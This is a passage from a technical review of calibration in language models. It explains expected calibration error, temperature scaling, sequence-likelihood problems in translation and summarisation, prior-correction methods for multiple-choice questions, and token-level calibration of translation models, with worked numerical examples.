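# Calibration of language models in translation, summarisation and dialogue, compared with multiple-choice tasks

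## What calibration means for a classifier and for a text generator

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea mainly for classifiers, which are models that pick one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative, or option A, B, C or D. For classifiers, calibration has an exact definition and a standard measure.

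A text generator writes one token at a time and has no fixed list of complete answers to choose from. Researchers still use the term "calibration" in translation, summarisation and dialogue, but they give it several meanings. Whether a method developed for classifiers works for text generators, or the reverse, depends a good deal on which meaning its developers intended.

### Confidence and how to check it

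A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every label on its list. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the numbers add up to one. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

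P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), a paper on language models that classify text after seeing a few examples in the prompt, still uses this definition. It adds that such models tend to be overconfident, so substantially fewer than 90 per cent of the predictions they make with confidence above 0.9 may be right.

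No finite dataset allows a test at every value of p, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and bars below the diagonal mean overconfidence. (Some authors swap the axes, among them Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, and overconfidence then lies above the line.)

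Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the number of predictions altogether, acc is the share of the bin that is right and conf is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a classifier with four labels makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
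|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.135, or 13.5 per cent.

This example shows two weaknesses of ECE. The first is that it depends on bin width. If all 100 predictions go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.675 and the accuracy is 0.58, so the ECE drops to 0.095 even though the model has not changed. This happens because underconfidence in the low-confidence predictions now cancels some of the overconfidence in the high-confidence ones. Geng and colleagues list this sensitivity among the measure's drawbacks, and it means that ECE figures from studies with different bins are not strictly comparable. The second weakness is that a low ECE does not make confidence useful. A classifier that gave every prediction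 here a confidence of 0.58 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Temperature scaling

The best-known remedy for a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

probability of label k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

where z_k is the logit of label k. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The model itself stays as it is. Researchers choose T on held-out examples, taking the value that gives the correct labels the highest total log-probability.

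The softmax turns logits of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The top label stays the same at any positive temperature, so accuracy cannot change. This is because dividing by a positive number and exponentiating both preserve the order of the labels, and the softmax then divides every label's value by the same sum.

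Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and document classifiers, measuring ECE with 15 bins. For a 110-layer network that sorts pictures into 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. On news articles in 20 categories, it fell from 8.0 to 4.1 per cent. On Reuters news, where the classifier was already well calibrated, it rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.91 per cent. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that mixes all the logits with fitted weights, overfitted the held-out data and left the picture classifier with an ECE of 25.5 per cent, worse than with no correction.

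A single temperature cannot correct both errors in the three-bin example, where the classifier is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the bottom one. A temperature that lowers confidence in the top bin makes the bottom bin more underconfident. Temperature scaling also cannot change which answer ranks first, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property. A linear correction meant to change the top answer must therefore take another form, as several methods for multiple-choice questions do.

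### How a language model writes

A language model is a classifier that runs again and again. Its labels are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its list is a vocabulary of tens of thousands of them. Given the input and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program that runs it adds one token to the text and repeats the step, until a special token marks the end. The probability of a whole output, its sequence likelihood, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

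P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

where x is the input and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output.

Suppose a model is translating the French *grande maison*. It gives "big" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "large" 0.4. After "big", it gives "house" and "home" 0.5 each. After "large", it gives "house" 0.9 and "home" 0.1. The most probable whole output is "large house", at 0.36. A search that always picks the most probable next word misses it, because it starts with "big", and "big house" and "big home" each have a probability of 0.30.

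Beam search reduces this risk. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains that, at each step, the search extends the b best partial outputs with every word in the vocabulary and keeps the b best results. With b = 2, it keeps both "big" and "large" after the first step and finds "large house" at the next. Beam search is still an approximation, and *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which describes it as the standard method in translation, notes that it frequently fails to find the most probable output.

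Researchers mostly judge a generated translation or summary by comparing it with a reference, a version that a person wrote. BLEU, long the usual score for translation, counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, measures how much wording the summary shares with the reference. COMET is a neural network, trained on human ratings, that scores a translation from the source, the output and the reference.

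### Why ECE does not carry over simply

ECE needs a confidence and a yes-or-no verdict for each prediction. Text supplies neither cleanly.

The model above gives "large house" a probability of 0.36. Most readers would accept "big house" too, so the model's total probability for acceptable translations is at least 0.66. The 0.36 is the probability of one particular wording, not the probability of being right. Training does little to bring the two closer together. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, point out that most datasets hold a single reference for each input, so training never compares one plausible output with another.

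The probability of a sequence also falls as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an output of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12 and one of 50 tokens about 0.005. Nearly all long texts therefore fall in the lowest confidence bin, regardless of quality. If an output counts as correct only when it is identical to the reference, almost none are correct, so a near-zero ECE on whole summaries may only mean that confidence and accuracy are both close to zero. The usual fix is to divide the log of the sequence likelihood by the number of tokens, which corresponds to 0.9 per token for both outputs. This makes long and short outputs comparable, but the result is no longer the probability of any event, and there is no reason to expect 90 per cent of such outputs to be good.

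Because the product of word probabilities shrinks as an output grows, a wider search can also favour outputs that are too short. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives an example in which an empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1 and the correct translation falls below that by its third word. A search that keeps only the best partial output discards the empty translation early, but a wider beam can keep it. In *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), BLEU gradually drops once the beam is wider than three, because the search finds ever shorter outputs. An output three quarters as long as the reference gets only about 72 per cent of the BLEU score it would otherwise have had. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports another cause, which is that untranslated copies of the source in the training data make the model more likely to copy the source, and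 these copies appear more often in wider beams. In both cases, a better search for probable text produces worse text, which is strong evidence that sequence likelihood, under ordinary training, is a poor guide to quality.

Some researchers measure calibration at the level of single tokens, where the classifier definition still applies. They treat each position in the text as a separate classification, with the reference's token as the correct label, and compute ECE over all positions of all outputs. Geng and colleagues give the formula, along with a variant, weighted ECE, that uses the whole distribution instead of only the top token. Both the method's labels and its test conditions have limitations. "Large" counts as an error wherever the reference has "big", and the model is given the reference's earlier words at each position, whereas in actual use it continues from its own output, including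 any mistakes.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave models of up to about 70 billion parameters the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. Human text stayed about equally hard to predict from start to finish, but in the models' own continuations the uncertainty per token kept rising, which the researchers take as a sign of accumulating error. The fitted trends imply that a model ten times larger has a calibration error only about a tenth smaller for prose, and roughly half as large for code. These were mostly base models, trained only to predict text. Further training to follow instructions lowered the uncertainty but made the models worse at predicting human text.

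Even temperature scaling loses its main guarantee in text generation, because it preserves the ranking of tokens at each step but not necessarily the ranking of finished sentences. Applying one temperature to whole outputs would require summing over every possible text, so in practice it is applied to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro show that the two procedures give different distributions, and that the per-token version can even make a model's output less varied as the temperature rises. In the toy translation, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to add up to one. "Big" rises from 0.6 to 0.69 and "big house" to 0.35, while "large house" falls to 0.30, so "big house" replaces "large house" as the top choice. Applying a temperature of 2 to the new probabilities reverses the change.

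In their review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) similarly find that the measures in use are adequate for accuracy and calibration in a basic sense, but miss much of the meaning and variety of longer outputs.

### Four things that papers call calibration

For a classifier, probability calibration means that confidence matches how often the outputs are observed to be correct. This definition can extend to free text if someone first decides what counts as the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does this by sorting answers into categories before checking them.

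Ranking calibration depends only on the order of a model's scores, not their size. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues call a model calibrated when it assigns higher sequence likelihoods to better outputs for the same input. This is narrower than what Geng and colleagues call relative confidence, which ranks a model's answers to different questions by how likely each is to be right.

Prior correction removes the preference a model has for certain answers before it reads the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 two labelled film comments, one negative and one positive, followed by the content-free string "N/A" in place of a third. The model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent. Their correction divides each answer's probability by the probability it received for "N/A". A real review that scores 60 per cent Positive then comes out as Negative,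 since 0.60/0.618 is smaller than 0.40/0.382. The correction can change the top choice, which temperature scaling cannot do. Its aim is higher accuracy, which the paper distinguishes from matching confidence to accuracy.

Linguistic calibration concerns the confidence a model expresses in its wording. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) examine whether a chatbot's use of phrases such as "Obviously" and "I'm not sure, but" matches how often its answers are correct.

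A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a summariser might write two candidates for each of ten articles, giving one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If an editor prefers the 0.9 candidate every time, the ranking is perfect. But if the editor finds only six of those ten good enough to print, the confidence of 0.9 is 0.3 too high. A temperature of about 5.4, applied to the choice between the two candidates, would lower 0.9 to 0.6 without changing their order. If the summariser also opens every text with "There is no doubt that", it lacks linguistic calibration whatever its probabilities are. A model can also have an ECE of zero and rank every pair of candidates in the wrong order. This happens if it gives its preferred summary 0.6 each time and six in ten of those summaries pass, but the editor would always have chosen the other candidate.

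### Two ways of dividing the field

Geng and colleagues divide the research into generation and classification tasks. Generation covers translation, summarisation and dialogue, with methods that adjust token probabilities, train on sequence likelihood or change a chatbot's wording. For classification, which covers text labelling and multiple-choice questions, they observe that methods mainly aim to remove biases towards particular labels or answer positions. The division by task is therefore almost the same as a division by what "calibration" means, and researchers working on generation and classification may both report success at it while pursuing different goals.

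*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer classification, which sorts failures by what a model produces and what that should match, regardless of the task. Probabilistic miscalibration means that samples do not follow the distribution the prompt asked for, as when a model that should pick a random number keeps picking 7. Semantic miscalibration means that confidence does not match correctness. Distributional miscalibration means that outputs cover too little of the range of valid answers. Metacognitive miscalibration means that a model misjudges its own competence, for instance when it decides whether to look something up. These categories can overlap.

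The two schemes' categories overlap without matching one to one. The table shows where the four senses fall in each scheme. The placement in the last column is an interpretation, because Hu and colleagues do not use these four terms as their categories.

| Sense | Where Geng and colleagues treat it | Nearest category in Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probability calibration | Both halves | Semantic |
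| Ranking calibration | Generation | None of its own |
| Prior correction | Classification | None of its own |
| Linguistic calibration | Generation | Semantic |

Papers use the term "probabilistic calibration" in different senses. Mielke and colleagues use it in the classifier's sense, which Hu and colleagues classify as "semantic". *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) follows the newer usage. It reports on training 12 models to draw samples from a given distribution, which is unrelated to whether their answers are correct.

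Ranking calibration rewards a model for putting its probability on the candidate closest to the reference. A summariser that did this too thoroughly would get worse by the distributional standard of Hu and colleagues, because it would hardly ever write other summaries that are just as valid.

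## Correcting answer probabilities in multiple-choice questions

A language model answering a multiple-choice question works as a classifier. The prompt lists the possible answers, the model responds with one letter, and an answer key shows whether that letter is right. Researchers can therefore compute ECE without the difficulties that arise in translation and summarisation. They still have to choose which probabilities to treat as the model's confidence, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

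### Reading confidence from the answer options

The prompt usually gives the question and its lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose A gets 0.45, B gets 0.15, and C and D get 0.05 each. The remaining 0.30 goes to tokens that are not options at all, such as "The" or a line break. Measured over the full vocabulary, confidence in A is 0.45. The more common practice is to apply the softmax to the option letters alone, as *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) does for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects:

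confidence in option k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j), with j running over the option letters only

Dividing by the total probability of the answer letters raises confidence in A from 0.45 to 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. If A is right on 64 per cent of such questions, the letters-only figure is calibrated and the full-vocabulary figure is 19 points too low, even though the model and its answers are the same.

Researchers can also leave the options out of the prompt and compare the probabilities of the complete answer strings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that valid answers missing from the list can then take probability away from the correct option. For the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", the correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is just as good an answer but is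 not listed. A rare wording of the correct answer can lose probability to more common wordings in the same way. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

The usual way to correct for differences in answer length is to divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. This raises accuracy on some question sets and lowers it on others. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 57.6 to 77.2 per cent on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 67.0 per cent.

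In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that calibration was poorer when the prompt listed the options without letters and the model had to write out the full answer than when it only had to give a letter. They point out that a letter is a single token and has no paraphrases. Some of the good calibration on multiple-choice questions therefore comes from the format, and a model that answers in free text does not have that advantage.

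### Base models and post-training, 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on MMLU, the large BIG-Bench collection and several smaller sets. When the answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a logic test they found difficult. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks, so a model's score on a task is a poor guide to how far to trust its confidence on that task.

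Accuracy fell sharply and calibration worsened when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including 20 examples in the prompt did not help. Letter probabilities seem to be a better measure of how the listed options compare with one another than of whether any of them is right.

The team also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different question sets. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest evenly, this temperature lowers the 0.95 to about 0.63. Since one temperature worked for all three sets, the miscalibration must have been mostly uniform overconfidence.

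OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found the same pattern in a much stronger model. On a subset of MMLU, ECE rose from 0.7 per cent in the base model to 7.4 per cent after post-training, which included RLHF. Both versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training changed the model's confidence far more than its answers. OpenAI withheld the details of the training method, so readers cannot trace the change to a particular step.

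These ECE figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's plots include the probabilities of all four options, whereas Kadavath and colleagues compute ECE from the top option only, which they note gives a larger value. Suppose a model always gives its top option a probability of 0.90 and each of the other three 0.033. The top option is right 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. ECE is then 20 per cent if computed from the top option only. If computed from all four, it is the average gap, (0.20 + 3 × 0.067)/4, or 10 per cent.

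*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured calibration using only the probability of the selected answer. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55 per cent of the time.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

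Later commercial models often assign a probability of exactly 1.0 to one answer letter. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o did so on 22.7 per cent of MMLU questions and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7 per cent. Temperature scaling cannot correct these recorded values, because the other options have a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and dividing that by a temperature changes nothing. The paper's recalibration method transforms the raw probabilities before fitting a correction. With this method, GPT-4o had an ECE of 4.8 per cent on MMLU, its worst result on any of the benchmarks. The average ECE over all models on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, was 7.4 per cent.

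If base models are better calibrated, they might be used to correct post-trained ones. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) recalibrates post-trained models using a base model's confidence in place of labelled answers. On MedMCQA, the base version of Gemma-3-12B had an ECE of 4.4 per cent, and the post-trained DeepSeek-V3 had 6.7 per cent after being recalibrated with the Gemma model.

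Temperature scaling can also fail when probabilities are not at their maximum. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and fitted each correction on 1,000 labelled examples. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 62.4 per cent. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 35.1 per cent, while Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a slope, reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

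The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), suggests why. After temperature scaling it was 0.251, almost exactly the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would score. Temperature scaling can lower a right-or-wrong probability to 0.5 but no further, and this model was apparently right much less than half the time.

Confidence can also have a low ECE yet barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 14.9 to 0.5 per cent, but the Brier score was still 0.237. Always stating the model's average accuracy would score 0.25 at worst, so the recalibrated confidence was at most slightly better than a constant at making this distinction.

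In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using analyses they had preregistered, or fixed in advance. For multiple-choice questions, each model had to reason briefly, pick an answer and state a probability for every option. Across all the sets, the models' average stated confidence was 88 per cent, and 79 per cent of their answers were right.

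The overall gap of nine points hides errors in both directions. The table gives accuracy, average stated confidence and ECE, as percentages, for five of the models on logic problems from a law school admission test (LSAT) and on science questions (SciQ).

| Model | LSAT accuracy | LSAT confidence | LSAT ECE | SciQ accuracy | SciQ confidence | SciQ ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 88.8 | 57 | 91.1 | 94.5 | 5 |
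| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 85.6 | 50 | 96.9 | 92.0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.4 | 71.4 | 33 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 5 |
| GPT-o3 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 15 | 98.1 | 82.7 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 98.0 | 1 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy differs by about 60 points between the two sets, but its confidence differs by only six. It is therefore far too confident on the hard questions and slightly underconfident on the easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect and have long observed in people. GPT-o3 was underconfident on both sets. The LSAT figures come from 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

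To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues also asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the actual age. They compared the models' answers with the true probability from official life tables. Models were overconfident when the margin was one year, with an average stated confidence of 34.2 per cent against a true probability of 9.6 per cent. They were underconfident when it was 20 years, with 80.5 per cent against 92.0 per cent. Some models had evidently memorised the tables, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded responses that showed signs of memorisation.

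For GPT-4o and two Llama models, they also compared stated confidence with the letter probabilities. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in most cases, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison puts letter probabilities at a disadvantage. Once a model's reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the model gives the letter C a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Kadavath and colleagues read the letter probabilities directly after the question, so their results measure something different.

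### Dividing out what the model favours in advance

None of these measurements involves changing the answer. Prior correction does change it, and its main forms share one formula:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x₀)

Here x is the full prompt, y is a possible answer and x₀ is a prompt without the question's content. Each method selects the answer with the highest score. The methods differ mainly in their choice of x₀.

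*Calibrate Before Use*, by Zhao and colleagues, shows why a correction is needed. Reordering four labelled film reviews in the prompt could change the accuracy of a smaller GPT-3 model from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt or near its end, and words common in its training data. In one prompt with three positive examples followed by a negative one, nearly 90 per cent of the predictions were negative.

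Their method, contextual calibration, is the division by the "N/A" probabilities described earlier. In practice, they average the probabilities for "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. In matrix form, the correction is

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p₀)⁻¹ and b = 0

where p holds the label probabilities for the real input and p₀ those for the content-free one. Suppose the content-free input gives positive 0.7 and negative 0.3, and a review gives 0.65 and 0.35. Dividing gives

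- positive: 0.65/0.70 = 0.929
- negative: 0.35/0.30 = 1.167

Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.44 and 0.56, so the answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the method is equivalent to moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. For one real prompt, Zhao and colleagues found the best threshold was 0.68, which gave 94 per cent accuracy.

The gains were largest where the uncorrected model did badly. With no examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 43.9 to 73.9 per cent. With eight examples, it lowered the model's accuracy on film reviews from 95.6 to 95.3 per cent. The gains also depended on the content-free input. In a film-review test where uncorrected accuracy was 66.5 per cent, using "the" raised it to 69.1 per cent and using "the man." raised it to 79.4 per cent.

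Domain-context calibration, which Geng and colleagues credit to Fei and colleagues (2023), replaces the fixed string with random words and averages over several such texts:

P(y | x₀) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ P(y | random text m)

*Batch Calibration* (2023) found that both methods fail on QNLI, where a model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two strings match, and this supposedly neutral input biases the model towards saying that one follows from the other. The paper instead estimates the prior from a batch of real inputs. But if nine in ten reviews in the batch really are positive, the correction will wrongly lower the probability of "positive".

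Holtzman and colleagues designed their correction for complete answer strings. Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI_DC, uses a short phrase typical of the task as x₀:

PMI_DC(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)]

For "The bar closed because", the domain phrase is just "because". The score measures how much the context raises an answer's probability, so rare wording no longer counts against the answer. Suppose the bathing question raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" from 0.00001 to 0.0004, and that of "Cup" from 0.001 to 0.002. "Cup" is still five times as probable, but "Whirlpool bath" scores higher because its probability rose 40-fold while that of "Cup" doubled.

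With the largest GPT-3, PMI_DC had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5 per cent of the datasets. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it reached 58.0 per cent, compared with 33.2 for raw probability and 43.8 for the length-averaged score. It did worse than length averaging on HellaSwag, with 53.5 per cent compared with 77.2. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag depends more on whether an ending is coherent in itself, and PMI_DC divides that information out.

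Their explanation for the gains has weaker support than the gains themselves. They reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions so that the model scored the same string for every option, which removes competition between wordings. If their explanation is right, raw probability should then be more accurate, but accuracy rose for only four of eight models and fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent for the largest. This may be partly because reversed sentences are less natural.

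Researchers have also applied the idea to generated text. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) adapts the formula to structured records of what a user has asked for in a conversation, and other researchers have used a related score when generating summaries.

Lettered options remove the competition between wordings, but a model may still favour a particular letter. PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation, deals with this. The method, from Zheng and colleagues (2023), treats the observed probability as a product:

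P(letter i | question, order) ∝ prior(i) × P(content of option i | question)

One method estimates a model's prior, meaning its preference for each option letter regardless of the answer's content. It takes a small sample of questions and rotates the options so that every answer appears under every letter. For each sampled question, it averages each letter's log-probabilities over the rotations, then exponentiates and rescales the averages to estimate the prior. It runs each remaining question only once and divides the letter probabilities by the prior averaged over the sample.

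For example, a model might have a prior of 0.6 for the letter A and 0.4 for B, on a question where the content alone would give Paris 0.55 and Rome 0.45. The model gives A a probability of 0.65 when Paris is A and 0.55 when Rome is A, so it picks A both times. Averaging each letter's log probabilities over the two orders, then converting back to probabilities that sum to 1, recovers the prior. Dividing the model's probabilities by this prior and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives Paris 0.55 in either order. The correction is exact only if the preference for a letter is the same from question to question.

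### Higher accuracy without lower ECE

Zhao and colleagues and Holtzman and colleagues report accuracy, not ECE. Their results show that prior correction often improves accuracy, but they are not evidence that it improves calibration. All five methods estimate the prior without labelled answers, so none of them compares the model's confidence with its accuracy.

A correction can improve accuracy but worsen ECE. Suppose the content-free input again gives 0.7 and 0.3, and a model labels 100 reviews. It gives ten of them a 0.65 probability of being positive, but six of these are negative. It gives the other 90 a 0.10 probability of being positive, and 81 of these are negative.

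| Group | Confidence before | Right before | Confidence after | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 0.65 (positive) | 4 | 0.56 (negative) | 6 |
| 90 reviews | 0.90 (negative) | 81 | 0.95 (negative) | 81 |

The correction raises accuracy from 85 to 87 per cent, but it also raises expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.5 to 5.3 per cent, because it makes the larger group, which was already well calibrated, overconfident. If all the reviews were like the first ten, ECE would fall from 25 to about 4 per cent.

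The final step of contextual calibration is also ambiguous. Its formula applies a softmax to the divided probabilities, whereas the worked example rescaled them. For the review at 0.65, both methods give 0.56. For a review that starts at 0.99 positive, rescaling gives 0.98 and the softmax gives 0.80. Both methods always choose the same answer, so their accuracy is identical, but their ECE can differ widely.

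Calibrated confidence therefore requires a second step that uses labelled examples. A researcher can correct the prior first and then fit a temperature to the corrected probabilities. The temperature does not change the new ranking of the answers, so it preserves any gain in accuracy from correcting the prior.

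## Rescaling the token probabilities of a trained translation model

A translation model computes the probability of each token with a softmax, as a classifier does for its labels, so researchers can fit a temperature to it in the same way, using held-out translations instead of labelled examples. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) did this in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* and concluded that a single temperature was too crude. They tested six pretrained systems, which translated between English and German or from English into Vietnamese. Five were recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time, and the sixth was an early Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

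Kumar and Sarawagi measured calibration token by token against the reference, supplying the reference's earlier words at each position. Models train under the same conditions, so they expected good calibration, but expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 per cent. In the English–Vietnamese system's highest-confidence bin, average confidence was 0.98 but accuracy was 0.82. All five recurrent networks were overconfident, while the Transformer, which was trained with label smoothing, was slightly underconfident. Later work on label smoothing uses a harder test, in which the model continues from its own words.

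### How calibration changes the chosen sentence

Rescaling token probabilities can change which sentence is most probable, as it did with "big house" and "large house". Kumar and Sarawagi give an example in which this change corrects a wrong translation. The correct output is "That's awesome". For the first word, the model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, where a calibrated model would give 0.7 and 0.3. Its probabilities for the second word, 0.6 for "awesome" after "That's" and 0.91 for "ok" after "It's", are already calibrated.

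| | "It's ok" | "That's awesome" |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| After correction | 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

"That's" is the more probable first word in both rows, so a classifier that chose only the first word would give the same answer in each. The more probable sentence, however, changes. Before the correction, beam search with a beam of one finds the right translation because it drops "It's" at once, while a beam of two keeps "It's" and ends with the wrong translation. The correction applies only to the first word, whereas a single temperature would rescale both words.

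### Weighted ECE

Ordinary ECE checks only the most probable token at each position. Beam search also depends on the runners-up, so Kumar and Sarawagi use a weighted ECE that covers the whole vocabulary:

weighted ECE = (1/L) Σ_b | Σ_(t,y) in bin b P_t(y) × (δ_t(y) − P_t(y)) |

Here L is the number of positions, P_t(y) is the probability of token y at position t, and δ_t(y) is 1 if y is the reference token at position t and 0 otherwise. Each bin b contains every position-token pair whose probability falls in its range.

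Suppose a model gives "house" a probability of 0.6, "home" 0.3 and "building" 0.1 at each of ten positions. The reference has "house" at six of them, "building" at four and "home" at none. Ordinary ECE is zero, because the top token, "house", has a probability of 0.6 and is right six times in ten. Weighted ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12 per cent, because the model gives "home" too much probability and "building" too little.

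All of Kumar and Sarawagi's ECE figures are weighted, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for multiple-choice questions. *Full-ECE* (2024) proposes a measure for large language models that also covers the whole distribution. It does not compute a separate error for each token, because many tokens appear too rarely in any test set.

### Where the errors came from

The end-of-sentence token had the worst calibration. When the four-layer English–German network gave it a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended there only 60 per cent of the time. The recurrent networks overestimated this token's probability, which favours translations that stop too early, while the Transformer underestimated it.

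A second source of miscalibration was attention, the set of weights that determines how much each source word contributes to the next output word. The network passes on only a weighted average of the source words, so how widely the weights are spread has no direct effect on its confidence. Kumar and Sarawagi measured this spread by its entropy, which is higher when the weights are more even. For the English–Vietnamese system, ECE was 13.0 per cent at positions with entropy above 1.0 and 9.0 per cent at positions below it.

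The evidence for attention is less consistent than that for the end marker. In one German–English network, ECE was lower with diffuse attention (2.3 per cent) than with concentrated attention (3.8 per cent). Diffuse attention had the higher ECE, as expected, only among predictions with a probability above 0.8 (5.9 per cent against 3.9). There are no figures for the Transformer because it computes several sets of attention weights in parallel.

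The recurrent networks also gave too much probability to tokens they rated likely and too little to those they rated unlikely, while the Transformer did the reverse.

### A temperature that varies by token

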